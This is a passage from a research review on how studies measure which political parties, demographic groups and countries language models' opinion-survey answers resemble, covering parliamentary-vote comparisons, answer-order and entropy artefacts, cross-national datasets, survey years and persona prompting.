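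Neither set can identify a closest group, because the study includes no answers from voters or parties. A score of zero means equal net agreement with the statements that two researchers labelled left and those they labelled right. The average voter in any country might score far from zero.

### Votes in parliament

Using every proposal put to a vote avoids the need to pick statements. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected motions and party votes from three parliaments: 2,701 Dutch motions from 2022 to 2024, 10,584 Norwegian ones from 2018 to 2024, and 2,480 Spanish ones from 2016 to 2025. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often argues for it. They told each model to vote for or against each motion, and also allowed it to abstain on the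 Spanish ones. The main test didn't mention any party. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and six small open models, plus a Norwegian model for the Norwegian motions and a Spanish model for the Spanish ones.

The researchers compared the models' votes with the parties' votes in two ways. They calculated the share of motions on which a model and a party voted alike, and they placed models and parties on a map with an economic left–right axis and a cultural axis that runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The parties' positions came from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties. To place the models, the researchers fitted a regression to predict these ratings from the parties' votes, then applied it to the models' votes.

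| Country | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement | Nearby parties on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Socialist Party, Party for the Animals, GreenLeft–Labour, DENK | PVV, Forum for Democracy | Economics: D66, GreenLeft–Labour, Volt. Culture: DENK, ChristenUnie, CDA |
| Norway | Red, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party | Labour, Socialist Left, Red, Greens |
| Spain | Left-wing parties | PP, Vox | PSOE, ERC, Junts |

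The two methods agree on the broad direction in all three countries. They agree less on the nearest party, even though they use the same votes. In the Netherlands, GreenLeft–Labour is among the parties that models most often vote with. But on the cultural axis it scores about 1 to 2, while the models score around 5 to 6, near the Christian democratic CDA. In Spain, the map puts Junts, a centrist Catalan party, among the parties nearest the models.

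The method behind the map may explain some of this. The regression was fitted to at most 15 parties per country, and it uses only the voting patterns that correlate with the experts' ratings. If a model's votes follow no party's pattern, their effects largely cancel out and the model is placed near the centre. A central position can therefore come from moderate voting or from voting that has little to do with party lines.

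When a study uses all the motions, the politicians who file them choose the items instead of the researchers. A parliament may vote on dozens of motions about one crisis and none about a subject that the parties see no advantage in raising. Each motion counts once, as each question does in OpinionQA, so the subjects with the most motions have the most weight.

How often a model votes in favour can also affect which party it appears closest to. Suppose a model votes for 80% of motions regardless of their content, while party L votes for 70% of them and party R for 50%. The model would agree with L on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of motions and with R on 50%. L would lead by 12 percentage points without any political resemblance to the model. Whether this affects the result in a given parliament depends on how the parties vote. A model's tendency to vote in favour would most increase its agreement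 with opposition parties that file and support many motions.

Chen and colleagues also tested the models on the motions with a party named as the author. Attributing a motion to a right-wing party made most models less likely to support it. GPT-4o mini showed this effect in all three countries. Two questionnaires with the same proposals could therefore give different results if only one identifies the party behind each proposal.

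### Writing requests and voting advice

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took the issues in *IssueBench* from real requests to chatbots. They grouped requests from five collections of conversations by subject and extracted 212 political issues, from capitalism to the Yugoslav Wars. They then inserted the issues into templates for writing tasks, also taken from real requests, such as "write a blog about [issue]". Eight models each wrote five texts per request, using 1,000 templates. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, also classified all the texts on a five-point scale from entirely in favour of the issue to entirely against it.

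The researchers compared the models with voters using iSideWith.com, a website where millions of volunteers answer political questions. Only 20 of its questions matched one of the 212 issues. For each match, they calculated the share of Democratic or Republican voters who supported the issue minus the share who opposed it, and did the same with the models' texts. Scores could range from −1 to 1. On legalising same-sex marriage, Democrats scored +0.96, Republicans −0.24 and the models +0.91 to +0.95.

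The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On a yes/no question, halving these distances gives the normalised distances used in the closeness score, so the equivalent scores would be about 0.85 for Democrats and 0.60 for Republicans, a lead of 0.25. On the full OpinionQA pool, Democrats led by 0.047 for GPT-4.1, less than a fifth of that.

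The two figures come from different models and tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the choice of issues probably explains much of the gap. On same-sex marriage, the two parties' voters are 0.60 apart in normalised distance, and a model at +0.93 is 0.57 closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Röttger and colleagues note that the 20 issues are polarising and may not represent US politics as a whole. People who volunteer to answer political questions on a website may also be more partisan than Pew's randomly recruited panel.

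A model can be closest to Democrats and still disagree with them. On ten issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, scoring −0.04, while the models opposed it, scoring around −0.5. The scale also gives a balanced text the same score as an evenly divided electorate, so a model that wrote only balanced texts about the death penalty would score 0 and match Democrats almost perfectly.

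The Wahl-O-Mat is a voting-advice tool that Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education releases before major elections. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) put its 38 statements from the 2025 federal election to seven open models in German and English, and compared the answers with the parties' official positions. All seven models were closer to left-leaning parties overall, but their agreement differed little between the left and centre-left parties. When the researchers divided imaginary parliamentary seats according to each model's agreement with the parties, the right-leaning parties got few seats and the others shared the rest about equally.

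They turned these seats into a position between −100% and 100% by lining up the five main parties in their seating order, from Die Linke on the left to the AfD on the right, with zero at the middle of the row. The largest models were 22% left of the midpoint on average and the smallest 9%. The Bundestag that voters actually elected was 37% to the right.

### How much weight to give a recurring lean

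A lean to the left appears with the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey items, in all three parliaments, on IssueBench's 20 issues and in the Wahl-O-Mat. It also appears in the Cooperative Election Study items that Aldahoul and colleagues gave to 43 models, including much more recent ones. The sources of these items include Norwegian legislators, academic survey researchers and ordinary chatbot users, so a slant in one group's choice of questions is very unlikely to have produced all these results.

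Sampling noise is an equally poor explanation. If each of the seven item sets from the Political Compass Test to the Wahl-O-Mat were equally likely to lean either way, all seven would lean the same way only once in 64 times. A flaw shared by the studies is a more serious possibility, but answer format alone can't explain the lean. Most of these studies require short answers to contested statements, and some don't correct for a tendency to agree. But the lean also appears in Faulborn and colleagues' score, which corrects for that tendency and mostly uses free-text answers, and in IssueBench, which uses whole pieces of writing.

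The subjects vary less, because parties, quiz writers and voting websites all look for questions on which left and right disagree, so the same disputes over welfare, immigration, the environment and minority rights come up repeatedly. Agreement between such questionnaires is good evidence that a model will take the left's side in those disputes, but much weaker evidence about subjects they rarely cover. For example, the text-davinci models leaned towards liberals over OpinionQA as a whole but towards conservatives on religion, and more questions on taxes or climate policy wouldn't have revealed that exception.

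A shared direction also doesn't determine which group is closest. A model to the left of the midpoint can be closest to moderates, social democrats, greens or the far left. In the Dutch and Spanish results, two analyses of the same votes give different closest groups, and the German models were about equally close to several parties. IssueBench includes only two groups of voters, so its result can't show whether independents would have been closer than Democrats. Agreement on the direction therefore supports "closer to Democrats than to Republicans" far better than "closest to liberals", which also requires the model to be closer to liberals than to moderates.

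The studies can't be combined into a single estimate of how far left the models are, either. Each study defines its own zero point, and a model's distance from it depends on how many divisive items the pool contains. The studies also have few models in common. GPT-3.5 leans left both on the questionnaires of Faulborn and colleagues and in the three parliaments, and GPT-4o mini leans left in the parliaments and on IssueBench. For most of the other models, a difference between two studies could come from the model as easily as from the questions. To separate the two, a study would have to give the same model several questionnaires and compare its answers with those of the same people. Faulborn and colleagues did only the first of these. The general direction stayed the same across questionnaires, but up to a fifth of the pairs of models switched order.

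## Why a group with evenly spread answers can look closest

All of these comparisons assume that a model's answers depend on the content of the questions. A program that gives every option the same probability on every question has no opinions, but it will still appear closest to the group whose answers are most evenly spread over the options.

Entropy measures how even a spread is. If a share s(i) of a group chooses option i, the entropy of the group's answers is

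H = −Σ s(i) × log₂ s(i)

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when all N options are equally popular. Dividing by that maximum gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 whatever the number of options. Here are two invented groups on a four-option item, with their closeness to uniform answering (25% on each option):

| | A | B | C | D | Normalised entropy | Closeness to uniform |
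|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group J | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Group K | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.75 | 0.70 |

To turn the uniform distribution into J's, we move 0.15 from A to B and 0.15 from D to C (one step each). The work is 0.30, and dividing by 3 gives a distance of 0.10. To turn it into K's, we move 0.15 from C to A (two steps) and 0.20 from D to A (three steps). The work is 0.90, and the distance is 0.30.

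On another item, K might split 10/40/40/10 and J 60/25/10/5, and the random guesser would be closest to K. In a pool with 60 items of the first kind and 40 of the second, J scores 0.82 and K 0.78. J's lead of 0.04 comes entirely from the mix of questions, and it is about as large as text-davinci-003's lead for Democrats over Republicans on OpinionQA.

Real groups differ in the same way. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, report how far uniform answering is from six groups on 59 four-option items about the economy, from a Pew poll of 2019. Converted to closeness scores, their distances give this ranking:

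| Group | Closeness to uniform |
|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.834 |
| Republican | 0.832 |
| Upper-income | 0.827 |
| Protestant | 0.825 |
| Democrat | 0.763 |
| Very liberal | 0.744 |

On these items, a random guesser is 0.070 closer to Republicans than to Democrats. This can only be because Democrats' answers are less evenly spread across the options.

Entropy is a good but inexact guide to such a ranking because it ignores the order of the options. A group that answers 40/40/10/10 has the same entropy as J, but its closeness to uniform is 0.80, compared with 0.90 for J, because most of its answers are at one end of the scale.

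A model can rank groups in the same order as the guesser even if its answers aren't perfectly uniform. If its answers are on average within 0.02 of uniform, then by the triangle inequality, each group's score for the model is within 0.02 of its score for the guesser. Any two groups whose scores for the guesser differ by more than 0.04 are therefore in the same order for the model.

### Census questions as a test

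*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested whether real models behave like this guesser. The final version, published in 2024, covers 43 models, from the small GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models answered 25 multiple-choice questions on topics such as sex, health insurance, employment and income. The questions came from the 2019 American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. The Bureau's public sample contains the answers of about 3.2 million people.

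None of these items measures an opinion, and a model has no basis for answering whether an unnamed "person" gave birth in the past year. The items are useful because people's answers are spread much more evenly on some than on others. Americans split almost equally on sex, while nearly all answer "no" to the question about giving birth. If a model's answers reflected a population, their entropy would vary from question to question as the population's does.

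With the options in their original order, the entropy of the models' answers differed a good deal between models but much less between questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced this largely to the answer letters. All the models tended to pick the option labelled A, and the smallest ones picked it most of the time. When they replaced the letter B with I, small models favoured I, perhaps because "I" starts even more English sentences than "A" does.

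To cancel out such biases, the researchers asked each question with the answers in every possible order and averaged the results. In their example, a model gives "A" a probability of about 0.8 whether A stands for yes or for no, so averaging gives yes a probability of about 0.5. They capped the number of orders at 5,000 for questions with more than six answers, and at 50 for OpenAI's models, which cost money to query.

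The base models' adjusted answers had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question. Tuned models' entropy varied more, but their answers were still generally more even than the census. An adjusted answer near uniform shows only that the content of the options made little difference, not that the model holds balanced views. A model that always picks A ends up uniform after averaging over the orders of the options, just like one that gives each option the same probability every time.

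Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then compared the adjusted answers with the whole census, with each of the 50 states and with uniform answering. Most of the census options have no natural order, so they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the Wasserstein distance:

divergence(m, g) = average over items of Σ m(i) × log [ m(i) / g(i) ]

Here m(i) and g(i) are the shares that the model and the reference group give to option i. The divergence is zero when these shares match for every option, and it grows quickly when the model gives weight to answers that are rare in the group.

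Every model's answers were closer to a uniform distribution than to the census or any state. Even GPT-4, which came nearest to the human answers, was closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 items. Tuning didn't consistently bring models closer to the census, though it seemed to help the largest ones.

For each model, the divergence between its answers and a state's answers fell roughly linearly as the entropy of the state's answers rose. Models from different developers, trained on different data, were therefore closest to the same states. The same tendency appeared before the researchers shuffled the answer options.

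### The OpinionQA rankings reconsidered

Opinion surveys gave much the same result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on OpinionQA's American Trends Panel questions, with 60 demographic groups, and on about 2,300 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys and the World Values Survey, with 60 national populations. They used the original studies' closeness measures, so their choice of measure can't explain the finding. Every model they tested was closer to uniform answering than to any demographic group or country, and groups whose answers had higher entropy again scored as closer to the models.

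They then checked the groups that Santurkar and colleagues had singled out as well or poorly matched:

| Trait | Finding in OpinionQA | Answers of that group on these items |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Base models closest to low earners | Nearest to uniform among income groups |
| Ideology | Base models closest to moderates | Nearest to uniform among ideology groups |
| Religion | Base models closest to Protestants and Catholics | Nearest to uniform among religious groups |
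| Age | People aged 65 and over poorly matched | Furthest from uniform among age groups |
| Marital status | Widowed people poorly matched | Furthest from uniform among marital groups |

For the base models, the evenness of a group's answers explains the ranking better than the amount of text the group has in the training data, which others had suggested as a possible reason. Evenness accounts for both the closest and the farthest groups, and anyone can calculate it without knowing how a developer trained a model. Explaining the ranking by training data would require the same groups to dominate every developer's data and a separate reason for each trait.

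This explanation has less support for the shift towards liberal and wealthy groups in two of OpenAI's tuned models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this shift too could be an artefact of the models' tendency to pick certain answer letters or positions. But because of the cost, they did not test OpenAI's models, including text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, on the opinion-survey questions. Santurkar and colleagues had also reordered the answer options and reported that their results held.

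Uniform answering can't produce this shift by itself either. Moderates are the ideology group nearest to uniform, but both tuned models scored higher with liberals. Text-davinci-003's answers were also far from uniform. According to Santurkar and colleagues, they amounted to an approval rating of more than 99% for Joe Biden. A 99-to-1 split on a yes/no question has a normalised entropy of only 0.08.

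Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did run on the American Trends Panel items, were also exceptions. All three were tuned and had the most training computation of the models considered. With the options in Pew's order, their closeness to a group had no correlation with the group's entropy. After the options were shuffled, the two were correlated, as they were for the other models.

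The researchers take this as a sign that order bias caused the departure. But shuffling also breaks up scales such as "a great deal" to "not at all", and a model that normally treats the options as a scale might respond less to their content once they are jumbled. OpinionQA's main results use the original order, so the entropy explanation can't be assumed to cover large tuned models tested in that order.

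### When a model bunches its answers

Unlike a random guesser, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option can appear closest to a group whose answers are less evenly spread. In the earlier example, a model certain of A scores 0.80 with K and only 0.50 with J, whose answers are more even. A model certain of D scores 0.20 with K and 0.50 with J, so the closest group depends on which option the model picks.

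If the model's picks have nothing to do with the questions, though, J again scores higher than K. A model that picks each of the four options equally often over many such items averages 0.63 with J and 0.56 with K. J scores higher because 80% of its answers are in the two middle options, which are never more than two steps from the model's pick. A group that answers 0/50/50/0 would score even higher, at 0.67, even though its entropy is lower than J's. Arbitrary but confident answers therefore favour groups whose answers are concentrated in the middle of the scale, which may often be the same groups that uniform answering favours.

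On cultural scales, countries with middling scores can likewise look well matched to a model whose scores are near the middle. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' scores for all countries were close together and near the middle of nearly all six dimensions, so it adjusted its closeness measure to allow for this.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have published a repeat of the full test, with shuffled options, unprompted answers and many groups, on models released after 2024. Partial evidence suggests that recent tuned models are more likely to bunch their answers than to spread them evenly, at least when they answer in text.

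Grief-Albert and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of three open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. Each model answered the 59 economic items 100 times in free text, without seeing the options, and a second model assigned each answer to an option. This removes the letters altogether. With no group in the prompt, the answers had the following closeness to those of all respondents, for whom uniform answering scores 0.818:

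| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.867 | 0.784 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.871 | 0.858 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.870 | 0.784 |

The base models did better than a random guesser, so their answers carried some information about what Americans think. Two of the three tuned models did worse than the guesser. They gave much the same answer repeatedly, even though their prompt asked for responses reflecting the full range of American opinion. Because of that instruction, the tuned results aren't pure default answers. A model that spread its answers evenly across the options would have matched the guesser's score exactly, so a lower score is not a sign of evenly spread answers.

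The results depend on how answers are collected. When Grief-Albert and colleagues used letter probabilities instead, the error of the Qwen3 14B base model rose to about that of uniform answering. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that tuned models' letter probabilities often don't match the answers they give in text. Near-uniform answers measured from letter probabilities may therefore not reflect what a chatbot's users read.

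*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) also found that recent open models bunch their answers. On a six-item questionnaire with five options per item, the models' answers without a persona had an average entropy of 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for people and a maximum of 2.32. The models put 60% of their answers on the midpoint and never used the second or fourth option. Bunching of this kind makes groups in the middle of a scale look closer to the model.

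*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence, although it doesn't measure default answers. It asked 45 models to predict how populations described in the prompt answered questions from 20 datasets. A score of 0 means a prediction was no better than giving every answer option equal probability, and 100 means it was perfect. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

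In a comparison of 13 base models with their tuned versions, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but the benefit shrank as people's answers became more even. It disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, and above that the base versions did better. Unlike the tuned models, a random guesser does best where people split evenly.

The older pattern may persist in reward models, which developers use during tuning to score a language model's answers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven reward models to score every answer option of 493 OpinionQA items, then converted the scores to probabilities. People earning under $30,000 and supporters of minor parties were among the closest groups, while people with stronger ideologies and some religious groups were among the furthest. The order was similar across models, with an average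 rank correlation of 0.67 over all groups and 0.91 over income groups.

Converting reward scores to probabilities can produce nearly even answers. Scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, for instance, become probabilities of 0.32, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.19. Seven models with small differences between their scores would all rank the groups in much the same order as a random guesser, whatever their preferences. Low earners are the income group whose answers are most evenly spread on OpinionQA, so the shared order that Elle treats as evidence of social bias could arise this way.

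## How the country and the choice of cross-national survey affect the result

OpinionQA compares models with groups of Americans. If a model is closest to American liberals or low earners, that is weak evidence about which group it would be closest to in another country, because the questions, the groups and the names of the groups are all specific to the United States.

Some survey topics matter in one country but much less in others. OpinionQA has many questions about guns, which would be an odd way to divide the public in a country where few people own them. Other questions have the same wording everywhere but a different subject in each country. Turks and Canadians who are asked how satisfied they are with the way democracy is working "in our country" are judging different political systems. If the prompt doesn't name a country, a model has to assume one or give an answer that isn't about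 any particular country.

Group labels can also describe different people in different countries. An American liberal is on the left, but in Germany or the Netherlands "liberal" usually refers to parties that favour free markets. People who attend religious services every week are mostly Christians in the United States and mostly Muslims in Egypt. An income just under $30,000 puts someone in OpinionQA's lowest income group, though it would be a high income in much of the world.

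Even a trait that means the same everywhere, such as sex, can go with different answers in different countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* that 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose a strong economy when Pew asked whether that or a good democracy was more important. American men and women can't both be above their combined average, so in at least one of the two groups, 41.2% or fewer chose the economy. In Russia, if each sex made up about half of the respondents, at least 66% of each must have chosen the economy, even if everyone of the other sex did. The majority answer was therefore different in the two countries for at least one sex.

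The model in the study gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. On this item, it would be at most 0.40 away from one sex in the United States but at least 0.65 away from the same sex in Russia. A score for "women" or "men" is therefore meaningful only if the country is specified.

### GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus and colleagues did the founding cross-national study of this kind. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 items, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Every item counts equally, so Pew's questions have 86% of the weight.

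The researchers used a language model to sort the items by topic, and most fell under "politics and policy" or "regions and countries". In one item, respondents say whether the government of the United States respects the personal freedoms of its people. Americans are judging their own government and other respondents are judging a foreign one, so two publics with identical views on freedom could still answer differently.

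The similarity measure also differs from OpinionQA's. It is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the model's distribution m and the country's distribution g with the average of the two, a:

distance(m, g) = √[ ½ KL(m, a) + ½ KL(g, a) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the census comparison above. Like total variation, the Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the order of the options. Scores from GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA therefore aren't on a common scale, and the two measures can rank countries differently.

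Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model, tuned with human feedback and a written list of principles. Its default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The main conclusions changed little when the researchers shuffled the answer options. The amount of human-feedback training had no strong effect on which countries' opinions the answers resembled.

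A second experiment used a form of persona prompting, in which the researchers asked the model how someone from a named country would respond. They did this for six countries, and the model's answers became most similar to those of people in the country named. The match was often crude. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, about 31% of both Americans and Russians answered "morally unacceptable". The model gave that option a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked about Russians. It gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it.

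In the third experiment, the model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and the prompts didn't name a country. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Bad translation is an unlikely explanation, because native speakers rated samples of the translations 4.62 to 4.88 out of 5 on average.

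*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found more benefit from translation. In its tests of eight models on World Values Survey items, switching to the local language helped in over 82% of 240 combinations of model, country and prompting method. When the prompt didn't name a country, average closeness to China rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese, and to Germany from 0.841 in English to 0.861 in German. The models were newer, the questions came from the survey's own translations, and the prompt asked for percentages instead of a letter, so any of these could explain the difference from the 2023 result.

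The two findings also conflict less than they seem to, because a claim that translation "works" may mean only that a country's score rose, not that the country became the closest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.850 with China when prompted in Chinese, well below the 0.897 it scored with the United States when prompted in English.

### When countries answer different questions

GlobalOpinionQA doesn't have answers from every country to every question. Durmus and colleagues calculate a country's answer distribution only for questions that someone there answered, which would be unnecessary if every country had answered all 2,556. Averaging over the available questions means ranking countries on different sets of questions, so the ranking can be wrong even if every individual score is right.

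Here are two invented countries. The model is 0.02 closer to P than to Q on each of two topics, but the survey organisation asked Q fewer of the questions on religion, where the model is a poor match for both:

| | Closeness on technology | Closeness on religion | Items on technology | Items on religion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 0.82 | 0.62 | 100 | 100 | 0.72 |
| Country Q | 0.80 | 0.60 | 150 | 50 | 0.75 |

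Q ranks first by 0.03, even though the model is closer to P on both topics. This is less of a concern within the United States, because members of all 60 OpinionQA groups answered the same polls.

The remedy is to recalculate the ranking using only the items that all the countries answered, but this can exclude much of the pool. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* had 144 suitable items from the latest wave of the World Values Survey (a wave is one round of interviews across many countries). Only 75 were common to the last three waves, and adding a fourth wave would have left 48. Using a separate shared pool for each pair of countries keeps more items, but the results can be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A.

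A common list of items doesn't guarantee that one country will be clearly closest, either. The same study used 144 items and found DeepSeek-R1 closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). The gap between top and bottom is large, but the United States leads Chile by only 0.0024.

Part of Chile's high score comes from its opinions being close to the average across countries. Countries like this tend to score well with any model that isn't extreme. The study also scored each country against the average answers of people in all the countries. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia were close to DeepSeek-R1 but even closer to this average. The United States was about as close to the model as to the average.

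China did not score especially high with DeepSeek-R1, even though the model is Chinese and handles Chinese well. The model's ranking of countries resembled GPT-4's, so a model's country of origin is a poor predictor of which country it will be closest to.

### What a country's name adds, and why some rankings come out backwards

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) separates the effect of a country's name from that of other traits. Wang took 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey, described each of them to two small open models from the Qwen and Llama families, and asked the models to answer 42 items as that person. Because the models answered as personas, the study doesn't identify which country is closest to their default answers.

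For each item, Wang calculated the correlation between the countries' real average answers and their simulated ones. This correlation is 1 if the simulated averages rise exactly in line with the real ones, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if countries with higher real averages tend to have lower simulated ones. When Qwen was given only a respondent's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation over the items was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone also gave 0.52. Details such as education, income and political views brought no consistent improvement, and the median with the full profile was 0.44.

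Naming the wrong country in the prompt lowered the correlation between the model's answers and those from the respondents' real country. On items with ordinary scales, the median correlation was 0.34 with the wrong name, 0.40 with no name and 0.56 with the right one. The model was therefore responding to the particular country in the prompt. Wang's design can't show whether it drew on knowledge of survey results or on national stereotypes.

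Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 items. Ten of these were reverse-coded, so a higher number meant less of what the question asked about. One asks whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 1 is the strongest agreement. The prompt described the scale only as "Scale: 1-5", and Qwen apparently treated a higher number as more agreement. Its correlation on this item was −0.82.

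A model can produce such a result even if its information about each country is accurate. Suppose that on a scale from 1 (full support for gay people's freedom) to 5 (full opposition), the average answer is 1.8 in a tolerant country and 3.2 in a less tolerant one. A model that reversed the scale would answer 4.2 and 2.8, which keeps the distance between the countries but puts them in the wrong order. The same mistake in a model's default answers could change which country it appears closest to, since a model that picked 5 to express full support would look closest to the country where opposition is strongest.

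Wang tested this explanation on 22 items, including most of the reverse-coded ones, by naming the two ends of the scale in words. With bare numbers, adding the country's name improved the ranking on ordinary items and made it worse on reverse-coded ones. With the ends named, adding the country's name improved the ranking on every ordinary item and on eight of the ten reverse-coded items in the main comparison. Llama showed the same interaction. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA give their options in words, so the direction is clear, but a study that reduces a survey to number ranges needs this check.

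A model can also rank countries well but get their scores wrong. Qwen's average answer was too high for all 30 countries, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. Averaging the real answers of a country's regional neighbours gave a more accurate estimate of its score on 41 of the 42 items. Closeness depends on the scores as well as their order, so a model with a fairly high correlation could still be far from every country.

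### The year of the survey

A country's closeness score depends on when the interviews took place, because opinions change. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) compared survey answers from 72 countries where the same question was asked at least twice between 1985 and 2022. The share of respondents in Bangladesh who said that army rule was a "very bad" way of governing fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018. A model that always answered "very bad" would have a closeness of 0.87 to the 1996 responses and 0.62 to the 2018 responses.

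Most shifts were smaller. Among 10,360 pairs of surveys on the same question in the same country, a quarter had a normalised Wasserstein distance of at most 0.03, which Saha and colleagues class as stable, and about a fifth had one of at least 0.10. But even a "stable" difference can be many times as large as the lead of the United States over Chile. Shifts on different items partly cancel in an average, but the survey year could still easily change which of two countries this close together comes first.

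Countries in the same survey wave are often surveyed in different years. *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation* (Qu and Wang, 2024) used the sixth wave of the World Values Survey, which surveyed Japan in 2010, the United States and Sweden in 2011, and Brazil in 2014. Comparing a model with Japan and Brazil in this wave therefore relies on opinions collected four years apart.

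Saha and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to predict the percentage of a country's people who would choose each answer to a survey question. The prompts named the country, so the predictions aren't default answers. For each model, the researchers dropped the quarter of question–country combinations on which its predictions were furthest from every survey. When the prompt didn't give a year, the remaining predictions were closest to the newest survey in 46–48% of cases and to an earlier one in the rest.

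The result shows that one can't assume an undated answer reflects current opinion. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the models favour the past, because each question has only one newest survey and often several older ones. A model whose answers were unrelated to survey date would match the newest survey about half the time if there were two surveys and a third of the time if there were three.

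*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found that, on the 75 items common to three survey waves, models were most closely aligned with contemporary opinion. This is compatible with the newest wave being the closest match on fewer than half of the individual questions, because a few large shifts can outweigh many small ones in the average score.

Naming the year in the prompt did not reliably bring predictions closer to that year's survey. It moved 20–44% of them closer and a similar share further away. The clearest benefit came from naming the older year on questions where opinion had shifted the most. Naming the newer year left many predictions unchanged.

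### Whether the same groups come first in other countries

Suppose a model's default answers are closest to those of educated people in the United States. To find out whether the same is true in Japan, a researcher would have to compare those default answers with the answers of educated and less educated Japanese people. The best-known multi-country studies instead used persona prompting and measured how well a model predicts individual people's answers.

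Qu and Wang gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the traits of World Values Survey respondents from six countries and asked whether it would prioritize environmental protection or economic growth. Its agreement with the respondents' real answers, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), was 0.239 in the United States, 0.024 in Japan and 0.006 in South Africa. The Japanese prompts were in Japanese, but the South African ones were in English, so language can't be the whole explanation.

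Within the United States, agreement was higher for men, white people, older people, university graduates, and the upper and middle classes. Qu and Wang didn't compare groups in the other five countries, so their study can't show whether this pattern is specific to the United States. The result for older people differs from OpinionQA, where people aged 65 and over were among the worst matched. Qu and Wang suggest that the choice of model may explain the difference, but they also asked a different question and used a different kind of prompt.

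For the 2024 European Parliament elections, *United in Diversity?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) gave three models background information on 26,000 eligible voters and asked them to predict how each would vote. The predictions largely failed. Their accuracy varied between countries and languages, and the models needed detailed information about voters' attitudes as well as their demographic traits. The models may not have learned how demographic traits relate to votes in some countries, or those traits may predict votes only weakly there, but the results don't show which.

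Newer models have similar difficulties. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6-sol answer eight policy questions as 640 Korean personas and compared the results with two national surveys. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, such as older and younger people, the personas differed in the same direction as in the surveys 49 times and in the opposite direction 51 times, with ten ties. In one question, respondents chose between stronger environmental penalties and voluntary efforts by citizens and firms. In the survey, 53% of people aged 60 and over and 49% of those aged 19 to 29 preferred penalties. Among the personas, support for penalties was lowest in the oldest age group, at 32%.

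Jang and colleagues found the same problem with American personas and Pew data, so the mismatch doesn't necessarily show that the models represent Korea poorly. Still, the mismatch means researchers can't substitute persona answers for real surveys to learn how groups abroad differ.

Jang and colleagues also report answers without a persona, which are closer to the default measurement. On six of the eight questions, GPT-6-sol chose the same position at least 99% of the time, while the Korean public's splits ranged from 51–49 to 70–30. When a model always picks one of two positions, its closeness to a group is the share of that group that chose the same position. The closest Korean group is then the one that most supports the model's position, and Korean survey data alone determine which group that is.

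The evidence from answers without a persona is better for a broad political direction. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) asked models to vote in virtual elections and found that they preferred the left in the European countries studied, as they did in the United States. This fits the results from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. But left-wing parties and their voters differ between countries, so a model that votes for the left in two countries may be closest to graduates in one and to people on low incomes in the other.

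## How the definition of the groups changes which one is closest

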